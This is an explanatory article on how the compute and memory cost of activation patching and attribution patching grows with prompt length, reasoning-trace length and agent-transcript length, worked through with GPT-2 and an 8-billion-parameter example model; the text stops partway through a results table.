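# How the cost of causal interventions on language models grows with prompt length and reasoning length

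## What is a causal intervention on a language model?

A causal intervention on a language model is a deliberate change to a value inside the model while it processes a text, made to see what happens to the output. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour, and how. The most common form is activation patching, in which the researcher replaces an internal value in one run of the model with the corresponding value from another run. Much of what researchers know about the method comes from sentences of about fifteen words, but models now routinely write reasoning and work logs a thousand times that length.

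### Tokens, layers and attention

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A token's place in the sequence is its token position. The model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) at each position and updates these vectors step by step. It then uses the updated vector at the last position to predict the next token.

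The model updates the vectors in layers. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used as the example below, has twelve. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads move information from one position to another, and then a feed-forward network (usually called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector already there, so the vector at each position is a running sum of everything the layers have written to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. A forward pass is one run of the model over a text, through all the layers. Researchers usually measure the computation an experiment needs in forward passes.

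GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads in each layer, 144 in all. At every position, each head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position 14, the head compares the query at position 14 with the keys at positions 1 to 14, converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values at those positions. The grid of these weights, with a row for each receiving position and a column for each source position, is called the head's attention pattern or attention map.

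That list leaves out position 15 because each head can draw only on its own position and earlier ones. Models of this kind learn by predicting each next token, and if a position could read the token to its right, the model could copy the answer instead of predicting it. An intervention at position 10 can therefore affect position 10 and everything after it, from the changed layer upwards, but it leaves positions 1 to 9 unchanged.

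The same rule makes the key-value cache possible. A model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the previous ones. The keys and values at earlier positions don't depend on later tokens, so software stores them instead of recomputing them, and computes only the vectors for the new position. The cache grows by a fixed amount with every token. An experimenter can also reuse the cached keys and values for all positions before the first change, but has to recompute everything from that point on.

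### One patching experiment

GPT-2 small usually correctly completes the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested it on more than 100,000 sentences of this type and found that it scored the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time. This task, called indirect object identification, is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the right answer is a single token, which makes scoring easy, and because the templates vary in controlled ways.

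Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes the experiment on exactly this sentence. It needs three kinds of run.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence and the researcher saves its activations. An activation is any value or vector that the model computes at one position.
2. In the corrupted run, the second "John" becomes "Mary", so that the sentence reads "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to". The right answer is now "John".
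3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted sentence again, but at one chosen layer and position the researcher overwrites the residual stream with the saved vector from the clean run. The rest of the computation then continues as normal.

The two sentences have the same number of tokens and differ in one. Zhang and Nanda (2023) recommend this kind of equal-length replacement in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. If the lengths differed, position 11 in one run would have no proper counterpart in the other.

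The measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library that many such experiments use, gives figures for a nearly identical sentence ("shops" in place of "store"), which comes to 15 tokens including a start marker. The clean run has a logit difference of 3.34, so the model rates "Mary" about 28 times as probable as "John". In the corrupted run the difference is −3.20. Researchers usually rescale the patched result so that 0 means no change from the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery of the clean answer:

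recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

With these numbers the denominator is 6.54. A patched run that came out at 2.6, say, would have a recovery of 0.89.

Each patch tests one layer at one position, so to find out which layers and positions matter, the researcher repeats the third step for every layer at every position. This is called a sweep. A site is a component at any position, such as the residual stream at the start of layer 7, and a node is one site at one position. The TransformerLens sweep covers 12 sites at 15 positions, so it has 180 nodes and takes 180 patched runs, each on a batch of eight sentences.

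In the early layers, only the position of the changed name matters, and a patch there recovers almost all of the clean answer. Around layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero), the effect moves to the last position, the word "to", and stays there. Patching the first clause cannot have any effect, because the two sentences are identical up to the changed name and the patch replaces each vector with an exact copy of itself. The words between the changed name and "to", "gave the bag", could have carried the information but evidently do not.

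A high recovery shows that the patched vector holds enough information about which name came second to change the model's answer. It doesn't show how the model uses that information. As Nanda points out, the model might detect the repetition at the second "John" and pass on the result, or it might pass on the name itself and do the comparison later, and the sweep would look much the same in both cases. A high recovery also doesn't show how the model works out that a name should come next, because both sentences call for a name.

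The experiment above is an example of denoising, which puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the behaviour depends on the original activation. The two methods can give different results when components are tested one at a time. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, denoising finds both and noising finds neither. If the answer needs both components together, noising finds both and denoising finds neither.

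### Why intervene, when one could just look?

Suppose a researcher finds that an activation always takes one value when the model answers "Mary" and another when it answers "John". The activation correlates with the answer, but it may be a by-product that no later layer uses. The researcher can test this with a patch, which changes the activation's value while the input and parameters stay fixed. The model then computes everything downstream from the new value. If the output changes, the patch caused the change. Medical researchers need large randomised trials to approximate this comparison, because they cannot observe the same patient both with and without a treatment under identical conditions.

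Attention maps are easy to misread, even though they show where a head draws its information from and so seem like better evidence than a correlation. Wang and colleagues found three heads in layers 9 and 10 that place, on average, 0.59 of their attention on the correct name when the model is about to answer. This suggests that the heads copy the name into the output, and the interventions supported that explanation. Replacing the heads' direct contribution to the output with values from a sentence about other people sharply lowered the logit difference. Two heads in layers 10 and 11 look similar on an attention map because they also attend to the correct name, but replacing their contribution raised the logit difference, which means they normally reduce the model's preference for the correct name.

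Another set of heads in the same study attends to the second "John" but transmits the position of the first "John", which earlier heads had written at the second. TransformerLens warns more generally that attention shows which position a head takes information from, but by the later layers the vector at that position may hold much that is unrelated to the token there. For example, the vector at a full stop may carry a summary of its whole sentence.

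The results of interventions can be misread. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three of the copying heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated for the loss. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Intermediate scores can also be misleading. The clean and corrupted logit differences in this task are almost equal in size and opposite in sign, so, as Nanda notes, a patch that only removed any preference between the two names would count as a recovery of about one half.

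A sweep can also miss relevant components. Zhang and Nanda patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time, averaging over 500 sentences, and counted a head as found if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. When they measured effects by the logit difference, they found only one of the three copying heads. Results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. In a separate test on factual recall in a larger GPT-2 model, peak effects were two to five times higher when they corrupted the prompt with random noise than when they swapped in a similar word. A patching result is therefore a causal claim only about a particular difference between two texts, scored in a particular way.

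Going from such results to a circuit, meaning a small part of the model's computation that accounts for the behaviour, took much more work. Wang and colleagues' circuit for this task has 26 heads, covering about 1.1% of the head-position pairs in their sentences. They traced it backwards from the output through repeated rounds of a more selective kind of patching, checking attention patterns along the way. The circuit reproduced 87% of the full model's logit difference, and they could not explain some of its parts. Their work covered one grammatical behaviour of a small model, on sentences that fit on one line.

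### Prompts, reasoning traces and agent transcripts

A prompt is the text a user or program gives the model. A reasoning trace is the chain of thought the model writes before its answer. An agent transcript is the record of a longer job in which the model repeatedly reasons, calls a tool (for example, to run a command or open a file) and receives the result, often for dozens of steps.

Prompts in actual use are far longer than the sentence about John and Mary. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed usage records from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. By late 2025 the average prompt had grown from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, and programming requests routinely exceeded 20,000. Replies averaged about 400 tokens. Some of the long prompts are probably transcripts of agents still at work, since an agent's next request normally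 includes the record of its earlier steps, so data like this doesn't clearly separate long prompts from agent transcripts.

Reasoning traces are mostly hundreds or thousands of tokens long, and their length depends heavily on both the model and the task. *TRACE* (2026) reports averages from 503 tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 5,199 for Alibaba's QwQ-32B. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2,773 tokens in one of the paper's experiments and 3,903 in another. Most of these models date from 2025. Harder problems can produce much longer traces. Length is already a practical obstacle. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), which measures how much the parts of a trace contribute to the answer, capped the context at 16,384 tokens and, for most of its models, excluded traces that exhausted the available memory.

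Agent transcripts are longer again. Two sets of coding transcripts give a sense of the ordinary case:

- *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a median of 36,000 tokens, from agents with a limit of 100 steps.
- *SHERLOC* (2026), whose agents only have to locate the faulty code in a software project, reports a median of 24,000. The model's own reasoning takes up about 19,500 tokens on average and tool outputs about 9,000, though the averages for the parts add up to more than the stated total, so the split is approximate.

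A reasonable estimate for the length of an ordinary coding transcript is 30,000 tokens, a round number midway between the two medians, but agent transcripts can be much longer. *IdeaTrail* (2026) contains 1,170 transcripts of agents developing research ideas, and 98.5% of them exceed 64,000 tokens counting the full record with its formatting (70% counting only the message text). The longest has 255,865 tokens. A transcript of one job may also be only part of a working session. In the coding sessions that *TraceLab* (2026) describes, a user makes more than nine requests on average, and the agent takes about eight steps and eleven tool calls per request.

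A 30,000-token text has two thousand times as many positions as TransformerLens' sentence, each with its own copy of every internal value, and every test has to run over the longer text. Gradient methods can estimate the effects of many patches at once, though less accurately. The short experiment also relied on a second text that differed by one token and on a one-token answer, and a transcript of an agent repairing software provides neither. The model may also have written most of the transcript itself, so a change near the beginning could have led to a different transcript if the model were free to continue from there. How do these experiments change when the text grows from twenty tokens to tens of thousands, and what can we still learn from them about the causes of a model's behaviour?

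## How does the cost of patching grow with prompt length?

A sweep over a longer prompt needs more patched runs, and each run processes more tokens. The two effects multiply, so a prompt ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much computation to sweep. The increase is steeper for texts of tens of thousands of tokens, where attention accounts for a large share of the computation.

### How many runs a sweep needs

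Patching S sites at each of T positions takes S × T patched runs (180 in the GPT-2 small example), plus one clean run and one corrupted run. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies patching to models that turn images and written instructions into actions, and describes the method's downside as needing a full additional forward pass for every layer and position.

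The prompt fixes T, but S depends on which components the researcher chooses to patch. For example, a model roughly the size of Meta's Llama-3-8B might have 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer. At each position, it has 32 sites if the researcher patches the residual stream at the start of each layer, and 1,024 if she patches the output of each head. AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts each head's query, key, value and output as separate sites, which would make 4,096. The researcher could also patch neurons, the individual values inside an MLP. A model of this size has roughly half a million of them at each position.

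GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, has 1,200 heads, so by Nanda's formula, patching each head at each position of a prompt of only 100 tokens takes 120,000 runs.

### What one run costs

Most of the computation in a forward pass is multiplying vectors by the model's parameters. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with P parameters needs about 2P operations per token, or 2PT for a text of T tokens. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook on running large models, derives this rule from the sizes of the matrices. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its MLPs, P should count only the parameters used for each token.

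Attention adds a second term, which depends on the number of pairs of positions. For each pair, comparing the query with the key takes 2D operations over all the heads of a layer, where D is the width of the model (4,096 here), and the weighted sum of the values takes another 2D. Since no position can draw on later ones, a text of T tokens has about T²/2 pairs. That comes to 2DT² operations per layer, and the whole pass through L layers costs

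operations per pass = 2PT + 2LDT²

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses a cost estimate of the same form, with one term that grows with text length and another that grows with its square.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, 2P is 16 billion and 2LD is 262,144. The attention term is tiny at first. At 1,000 tokens it makes up 1.6% of the pass. It equals the rest of the computation when

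T = 16,000,000,000 / 262,144 ≈ 61,000 tokens.

How To Scale Your Model puts the crossover at 8D, or about 33,000 tokens for this width. That figure is lower mostly because it includes all T² pairs of positions, while the calculation above leaves out the half in which a position would look ahead. Software that computes those pairs and then discards them would reach the crossover at about half the length calculated above.

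### The cost of a sweep at four lengths

Multiplying the number of nodes by the cost of a pass gives the cost of the sweep:

operations per sweep = S × T × (2PT + 2LDT²) = 2PST² + 2LDST³

The cost grows with the square of the length for short texts, because the first term dominates. As texts become very long, the second term dominates instead and the growth approaches cubic.

Suppose a GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and the researcher patches the residual stream at the start of each of the 32 layers, at every position in a 30,000-token transcript.

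1. The sweep has 32 × 30,000 = 960,000 nodes.
2. In each pass, the parameters account for 1.6 × 10¹⁰ × 30,000 = 4.8 × 10¹⁴ operations.
3. Attention accounts for 262,144 × 30,000² ≈ 2.36 × 10¹⁴.
4. One pass therefore takes about 7.16 × 10¹⁴ operations, or 1.8 seconds.
5. All 960,000 passes take about 6.9 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1.72 million seconds. That is about 480 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU working for an hour.

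The same calculation at four lengths gives these illustrative costs:

| Tokens | Nodes | Operations per pass | Time per pass | Operations per sweep | Time per sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 640 | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 0.8 milliseconds | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ | 0.5 seconds |
| 1,000 | 32,000 | 1.63 × 10¹³ | 41 milliseconds | 5.2 × 10¹⁷ | 22 minutes |
| 30,000 | 960,000 | 7.16 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8 seconds | 6.9 × 10²⁰ | 480 GPU-hours |
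| 200,000 | 6,400,000 | 1.37 × 10¹⁶ | 34 seconds | 8.8 × 10²² | 61,000 GPU-hours |

Increasing the text from 20 to 1,000 tokens makes it 50 times as long, and the sweep then takes about 2,500 times as much compute, almost exactly the square of the increase in length. Compute grows faster for the longest texts in the table. Doubling a 1,000-token prompt multiplies the compute by 4.1, while doubling a 30,000-token transcript multiplies it by 5.3.

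The patched runs are independent, so a laboratory with 480 available GPUs could finish the 30,000-token sweep in about an hour. It would still use 480 GPU-hours, and the result would cover only one behaviour on one pair of texts. The sweep at 200,000 tokens would take a single GPU about seven years.

These times depend on the hardware. EleutherAI, a research group that trains open language models, gives a rule of thumb of about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for the A100, an older GPU. At that speed, the 30,000-token sweep would take about 1,600 GPU-hours. The times also assume that the GPU is always calculating, which is reasonable for long texts but optimistic for a 20-token prompt, where a GPU spends much of its time on other things.

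Patching whole layers also takes fewer passes than patching smaller components. Kramár and colleagues note that compute is not a problem for such coarse patches on short contexts, but that patching every layer at every token of a long context can require a prohibitive number of passes.

### Finer sites, connections and more prompts

Patching the output of each head takes 32 times as many runs as patching each layer. The 1,000-token sweep then takes almost 12 GPU-hours, and the 30,000-token sweep takes about 15,000. Compute still grows with length in the same way, because S multiplies both terms of the formula.

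Patching every neuron separately can take billions of runs, even on a prompt of moderate length. Kramár and colleagues calculated in 2024 that Chinchilla 70B, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, has 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a 1,024-token prompt, or about 2.6 million at each position. One pass of this 70-billion-parameter model over such a prompt takes roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, so a complete sweep would take about 31 GPU-years at the GPU speed assumed above. Faster GPUs shorten that time but don't reduce the number of runs, and most of the texts that agents produce are much longer than 1,024 tokens.

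A node sweep shows which activations matter, but not which connections between them carry the effect. To find out, a researcher can patch an edge, the connection from one node to another, so that only the receiving node gets the changed value. The number of edges within positions grows in proportion to T, but attention also connects different positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, define three edges for every pair of positions that a head can connect. These edges carry the key and the value from the earlier position and the query from the later one.

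A text of T tokens has T(T + 1)/2 such pairs, counting each position paired with itself. The number of attention edges per head is therefore 3T(T + 1)/2. For the 1,024 heads of the 8-billion-parameter model this means:

- 20 tokens: about 645,000 edges, which take about 9 minutes to patch one at a time.
- 1,000 tokens: about 1.5 billion edges and 17,000 GPU-hours.
- 30,000 tokens: about 1.4 trillion edges and 78,000 GPU-years.

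The number of edges grows with T², where T is the prompt length, and patching each edge takes a pass over the text. Total compute therefore grows with T³, or with T⁴ once attention accounts for most of the compute in each pass. Haklay and colleagues say patching every edge takes a lot of compute even for their short prompts, and they estimate the effects from gradients instead.

Many studies avoid this growth by ignoring positions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) makes one decision per edge that applies at every position, and leaves position-aware circuit discovery to future work. The number of edges therefore doesn't depend on T, and only the cost of each pass grows. However, the resulting circuit cannot show that an edge matters at one position but not at another.

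All these figures are for one pair of prompts. Researchers often want the average effect over many pairs, since the result on one pair may depend on its names or wording. Calculating that average exactly means repeating every patch on every pair. Kramár and colleagues used 120 pairs in a reduced version of the indirect-object task, and Haklay and colleagues used 500 examples per task to find their circuits. The 1,000-token layer sweep takes 22 minutes for one pair, about 43 GPU-hours for 120 pairs, and about 180 GPU-hours for 500. At 30,000 tokens, 120 pairs would take about 57,000 GPU-hours, nearly as much as a sweep on one pair at 200,000 tokens.

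### Doing less work per patch

The estimates so far assume that every patched run starts from scratch, which repeats a good deal of computation unnecessarily. A patch leaves earlier positions and lower layers unchanged because of the order of computation described in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026). The researcher can therefore save the intermediate results of the unpatched run and recompute only the patched position and those after it, from the patched layer upwards.

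Keeping the key-value cache is enough for the earlier positions. Reusing the cache should not change the result, and *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) tested this for ordinary text generation. Six models each wrote 30 tokens twice, once with the cache and once recomputing the whole sequence at every step. Each model produced the same tokens both times, and recomputation took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) notes that commercial systems rely on the same property when they reuse stored caches across requests.

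TransformerLens supports both shortcuts. According to *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, the reference page for its main model class, a run can start at a chosen layer if the researcher supplies the residual stream there, and it can take the keys and values of earlier tokens from a cache. Researchers can also freeze the cache so that many runs can share the same beginning without changing the cache (*transformer_lens.past_key_value_caching*).

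A full sweep spreads patches evenly over positions and layers, so on average half the positions lie before the patch and half the layers lie below it. The parameter part of the cost therefore falls to 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of its full value. The attention part falls less because later positions attend to more earlier ones. A patch at position t requires recomputing a share 1 − (t/T)² of the position pairs, which averages 2/3 over all positions. On average, this applies to half the layers, so the attention cost falls to 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

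The saving is therefore about fourfold for short and medium texts, and it falls towards threefold as attention accounts for more of the compute. At 1,000 tokens, the layer sweep drops from 22 minutes to between 5 and 6. At 30,000 tokens, the factor is 3.6, which reduces 480 GPU-hours to about 130. At 200,000 tokens, it is 3.2, which still leaves about 19,000 GPU-hours. These savings are useful, but they are nearly constant factors, so they don't change the exponents that describe how compute grows with length. When compute grows with the square of the length, a fourfold saving allows a prompt twice as long for the same compute.

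The shortcuts also take memory. If the 8-billion-parameter model stores each number in two bytes and each head has its own keys and values, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token. That is about 16 gigabytes at 30,000 tokens, as much as the model's weights. The saved residual stream adds 8 gigabytes. Many newer models share keys and values between heads, which shrinks the cache.

Some experiments cannot use the cache. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) compares a base model with a further-trained version. It passes the residual stream of one into the later layers of the other at every position. This changes the values at all earlier positions, so the study turns the cache off and recomputes the whole sequence for each measurement.

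Cache reuse helps much more when two texts differ only near the end. Suppose a 30,000-token transcript and its corrupted version differ only within the last 100 tokens. The researcher can skip the first 29,900 positions because patches there have no effect, like those in the first clause of the sentence about John and Mary. That leaves 3,200 nodes to patch, and each patched run recomputes 50 positions on average. By the same arithmetic, the sweep takes about six seconds of computation once the model has processed the shared text. This saving doesn't apply when the texts differ early on, or when patches set activations to zero or to an average instead of taking them from a second text, because most or all positions then need testing.

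### Running many patches together

Batching processes several patched runs at once, and how much it helps depends on what limits the GPU's speed. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* explains that arithmetic speed, data transfer speed and memory size all limit how fast a program can run.

The 8-billion-parameter model has about 16 gigabytes of weights, which the GPU has to read from memory for every pass. At an assumed 3 trillion bytes a second, loading the weights takes about 5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for a 20-token prompt takes only 0.8. If the researcher runs the 640 patches one at a time, the GPU spends most of its time waiting for data, and the sweep takes over 3 seconds instead of the half second needed for the arithmetic. If she puts dozens of patched prompts into one batch, the GPU loads the weights once for all of them. The chip maker MatX describes the same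 benefit of larger batches for text generation.

Batching saves almost no time at 30,000 tokens. One pass contains 1.8 seconds of arithmetic, so saving 5 milliseconds of loading time makes it only about 0.3% faster. On these assumptions, arithmetic starts to take longer than loading at around 130 tokens, and beyond a few hundred tokens a batch of patches takes nearly as long as running them one after another.

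Batching therefore makes patching even faster in practice for short prompts but does little for long ones. Even a perfectly efficient GPU would have to perform all the operations in the sweep formula. A researcher can avoid the growth with T² only by making fewer patched runs, either by estimating effects from gradients or by patching units larger than a single position.

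## Does attribution patching remove the dependence on length?

Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed as a fast substitute for activation patching, uses gradients to estimate the effect of every patch. It takes three passes through the model whether the text has 20 tokens or 30,000, so the number of passes doesn't depend on T, although the compute per pass still does. Compared with an exact sweep, attribution patching removes one factor of T from the compute, but it estimates the effects instead of measuring them.

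### The formula

The gradient of an output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes. Suppose the logit difference rises by 0.4 for every unit added to some activation, and the patch would raise that activation from 2 to 5. The estimated effect is then 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Most nodes are vectors, so the researcher multiplies the change in each number by that number's gradient and adds up the products (a dot product):

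estimated effect = (activation in the other run − activation in this run) · gradient in this run

"This run" is the one that would receive the patch, which is the corrupted run in the experiment with John and Mary. Kramár and colleagues derive the formula as a first-order Taylor expansion, which amounts to assuming that the output keeps changing at its initial rate all the way to the new value.

Attribution patching runs one forward pass on each of the two texts to get the activations, then one backward pass to get the gradients. The backward pass starts from the number that measures the behaviour and works down through the layers, calculating each layer's gradients from those of the layers above. This produces a gradient for every activation at every position, so each node's score takes only one more dot product. All the estimates use the same gradients from the same unpatched run, whereas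 each exact patch requires a separate run.

### What the three passes cost

For the part of the computation that uses the model's parameters, a backward pass takes about as many operations as a forward pass. (Training takes twice as many, because it also needs gradients for the parameters themselves.) For attention, the backward pass does about twice the work of the forward pass, according to *LazyFlash* (2026), which speeds up training on long texts. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore take

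operations = 6PT + 8LDT²

For the 8-billion-parameter model and the 30,000-token transcript, this comes to about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 6 seconds. The same arithmetic at the four lengths used earlier, for the residual stream at the start of every layer, gives:

| Tokens | Exact sweep | Attribution patching | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 2.4 milliseconds | 210 times |
| 1,000 | 22 minutes | 0.12 seconds | 11,000 times |
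| 30,000 | 480 GPU-hours | 6 seconds | 290,000 times |
| 200,000 | 61,000 GPU-hours | 2.1 minutes | 1.7 million times |

Going from 1,000 to 30,000 tokens multiplies the compute needed for the exact sweep by about 1,300 and for the attribution patching estimate by about 49. The estimate's compute grows in proportion to length for short texts and approaches growth with the square of length for very long ones.

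Smaller components don't need more passes either. Patching the transcript's roughly 13.8 billion neuron nodes one at a time would take about 780 GPU-years, but the same three passes score all of them. Averaging over 120 pairs of transcripts takes 12 minutes, compared with 57,000 GPU-hours for exact layer patches.

Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates as a filter. The researcher ranks the nodes by estimated effect and then patches the top ones exactly, which exposes any whose scores were too high but misses important nodes whose scores were too low. At 30,000 tokens, each exact patch takes 1.8 seconds, so checking 1,000 nodes takes half an hour, far longer than computing the estimates.

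### Memory

Computing time is no longer the main obstacle at 30,000 tokens, but memory may be. The researcher needs activations from both runs at every node she wants to score, and the backward pass needs many of the same values. At two bytes per number, and with 14,336 neurons in each layer as in Llama-3.1-8B, one run over the transcript produces:

- **Residual stream:** 30,000 positions × 32 layers × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 7.9 gigabytes.
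- **Neurons:** 30,000 positions × 32 layers × 14,336 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 27.5 gigabytes.
- **Attention patterns:** 32 layers × 32 heads × 30,000² weights × 2 bytes ≈ 1.8 terabytes.

The first two grow in proportion to length, and the attention patterns grow with its square. On prompts shorter than about 450 tokens, the patterns take up less memory than the neurons, so a researcher can easily save them all. At 200,000 tokens, they would take up 82 terabytes. Half of each pattern is empty because no position attends to later ones, but storing only the other half would still take 0.9 terabytes for the 30,000-token transcript.

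A GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold the model's weights and the residual streams from both runs, but not the neurons from both runs as well. The usual solution is to save only the residual stream at the start of each layer and recompute the rest of the layer when the backward pass reaches it. Doing this for both texts takes about two more forward passes, which brings the total time to under 10 seconds. The neurons of a single layer take less than a gigabyte per run, but its attention patterns still take 58 gigabytes.

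Most current software never stores the patterns. FlashAttention, a widely used routine for computing attention on GPUs without approximation, works through the grid of positions in blocks. For each block, it calculates the weights, adds the weighted values to a running total and discards the weights. The backward pass recalculates them block by block. *Beyond the Utterance* (2026), a study of speech recognition on very long recordings, notes that the standard computation limits most devices to sequences of a few thousand steps because it builds the whole grid.

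Attribution patching works with such routines as long as the nodes are residual streams, neurons, or the queries, keys, values and outputs of heads, because the backward pass returns their gradients as usual. It does not return the gradients of the attention weights, so a researcher who wants them has to write her own routine or store the grid.

The scores can also take up too much storage. Position-aware circuit discovery scores edges in the same way, and at two bytes each, the scores for the transcript's 1.4 trillion attention edges would fill 2.8 terabytes.

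### One output at a time

A backward pass starts from one number. When explaining why a model chose one token, a researcher can use a logit difference as that number. But a long output contains many tokens she might want to explain, and computing separate scores for M of them takes M backward passes, all of which can use the same two forward passes.

One backward pass over the transcript takes about 2.4 seconds, so explaining each token of a 500-token final message separately would take 20 minutes. Doing the same for every token in the transcript would take about 8 hours, allowing for the shorter backward passes that earlier tokens need. M then grows with T, which reintroduces the factor that attribution patching removed.

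The researcher can avoid this by adding up the log-probabilities of all 500 tokens and running one backward pass from the total. This shows how each node affects the message as a whole, but a node that makes one sentence more likely and another less likely by the same amount would score zero. Span-wise attribution is a compromise that scores each sentence, rather than each token or the whole message.

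### Why the estimate misses some nodes

Kramár and colleagues identified two common reasons why an important node can get a score near zero. The first is saturated attention. A head's attention weights lie between 0 and 1, and when a weight is near either end, a small change in its attention score hardly moves it. Suppose a head puts 0.999 of its attention on one position, and a patch lowers that position's attention score by 10. The weight falls by about 0.96, to 0.04, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a fall of only 0.01, so the estimate is almost a hundred times too small. This affects queries and keys most, because they feed directly into the attention weights.

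The fix is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. This is simple for queries. The researcher combines the queries from one text with the keys from the other, which takes about as much computation as one ordinary attention calculation. Keys are harder because each one affects the attention weights at every later position. The straightforward method changes one key at a time and recalculates the weights of every query that can attend to it. With T keys, up to T queries per key and up to T weights per query, the computation grows as T³.

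Kramár and colleagues reduce this to T². Changing one key changes only one score for each query. The weights on all the other positions scale by a common factor, so one new score is enough to calculate all the new weights. At 30,000 tokens, the straightforward method recalculates about 9 × 10¹⁵ weights across the model's 1,024 heads, while the efficient one needs about 5 × 10¹¹ new scores. The full correction for queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes, or under 4 seconds for this transcript. The correction uses the gradients of the attention weights, which FlashAttention discards, but the algorithm handles one query at a time, so a purpose-built program could calculate each row of the grid, use it and discard it.

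The second reason is that a node's direct and indirect effects can cancel in the estimate. Suppose a node raises the logit difference by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimated total is zero.

Kramár and colleagues' fix, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. When the blocked layer is the one that carries the opposing effect, the score reflects the direct effect. In a 12-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI's Pythia series, GradDrop greatly improved the scores of three important neurons that the plain estimate had ranked far too low. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as the explanation predicts. The third had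 no direct effect, so its low score must have had another cause.

GradDrop takes L extra backward passes, or about half as many if the software reuses intermediate results. For the 32-layer example model and the transcript, 32 backward passes take about 76 seconds. AtP*, the method with both repairs, therefore takes roughly a minute and a half, about 14 times as long as the plain estimate. The number of passes still doesn't depend on length.

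In Kramár and colleagues' tests, attribution patching found the most important nodes with fewer passes than any alternative they tried, and the repairs reduced the number it missed. Averaging over many prompts made GradDrop less useful, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't on another. The three individual prompt pairs they used have 7, 13 and 15 input tokens. The 13-token pair is made of unrelated fragments of text, and accuracy on it was only slightly worse, so the method doesn't seem to need two closely matched sentences. These tests don't show how accurate the method is on a text a thousand times as long. Kramár and colleagues were unsure whether the approximation would hold for larger components such as whole layers, and they left long contexts to future work.

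*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a further problem, which arises when a head splits its attention equally between two positions that hold the same information. Lowering the score of one position moves attention to the other, and the head's output stays the same. The gradient for each score is therefore close to zero, so attribution patching misses both positions, as does exact patching of one score at a time. The problem could become more common in long texts, because an agent transcript may mention the same file name or error message dozens of times and so give heads many interchangeable positions to read from, but Edin and colleagues did not test this conjecture.

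GIM flattens the attention weights during the backward pass, so that the gradient approximates the effect of changing several attention scores together. It also makes two smaller adjustments to the gradients. It achieved the best results on a benchmark that tests whether a method can find the circuit behind a behaviour. It still takes one backward pass, so it adds almost no compute at any length.

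### Estimating and correcting the error

Two papers from 2026 go beyond these specific failures and ask how large the error is in general. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the next term of the Taylor expansion:

true effect ≈ estimated effect + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the activation, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. The plain estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation, and the extra term allows for curvature.

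Zhang and Wang found that curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the patched component's own curvature, such as that of a neuron's activation function, with almost no correlation between the two. Correcting for only the component's own curvature gave errors of more than 750%. They therefore calculate δᵀHδ through the full network, which takes a second backward pass but doesn't require the whole matrix H. For large changes, they divide the patch into K steps and correct each one separately, which in theory reduces the remaining error in proportion to 1/K².

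They compared the estimates with exact patching on three tasks: identifying indirect objects, recalling facts, and completing a year so that it is later than one already mentioned. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
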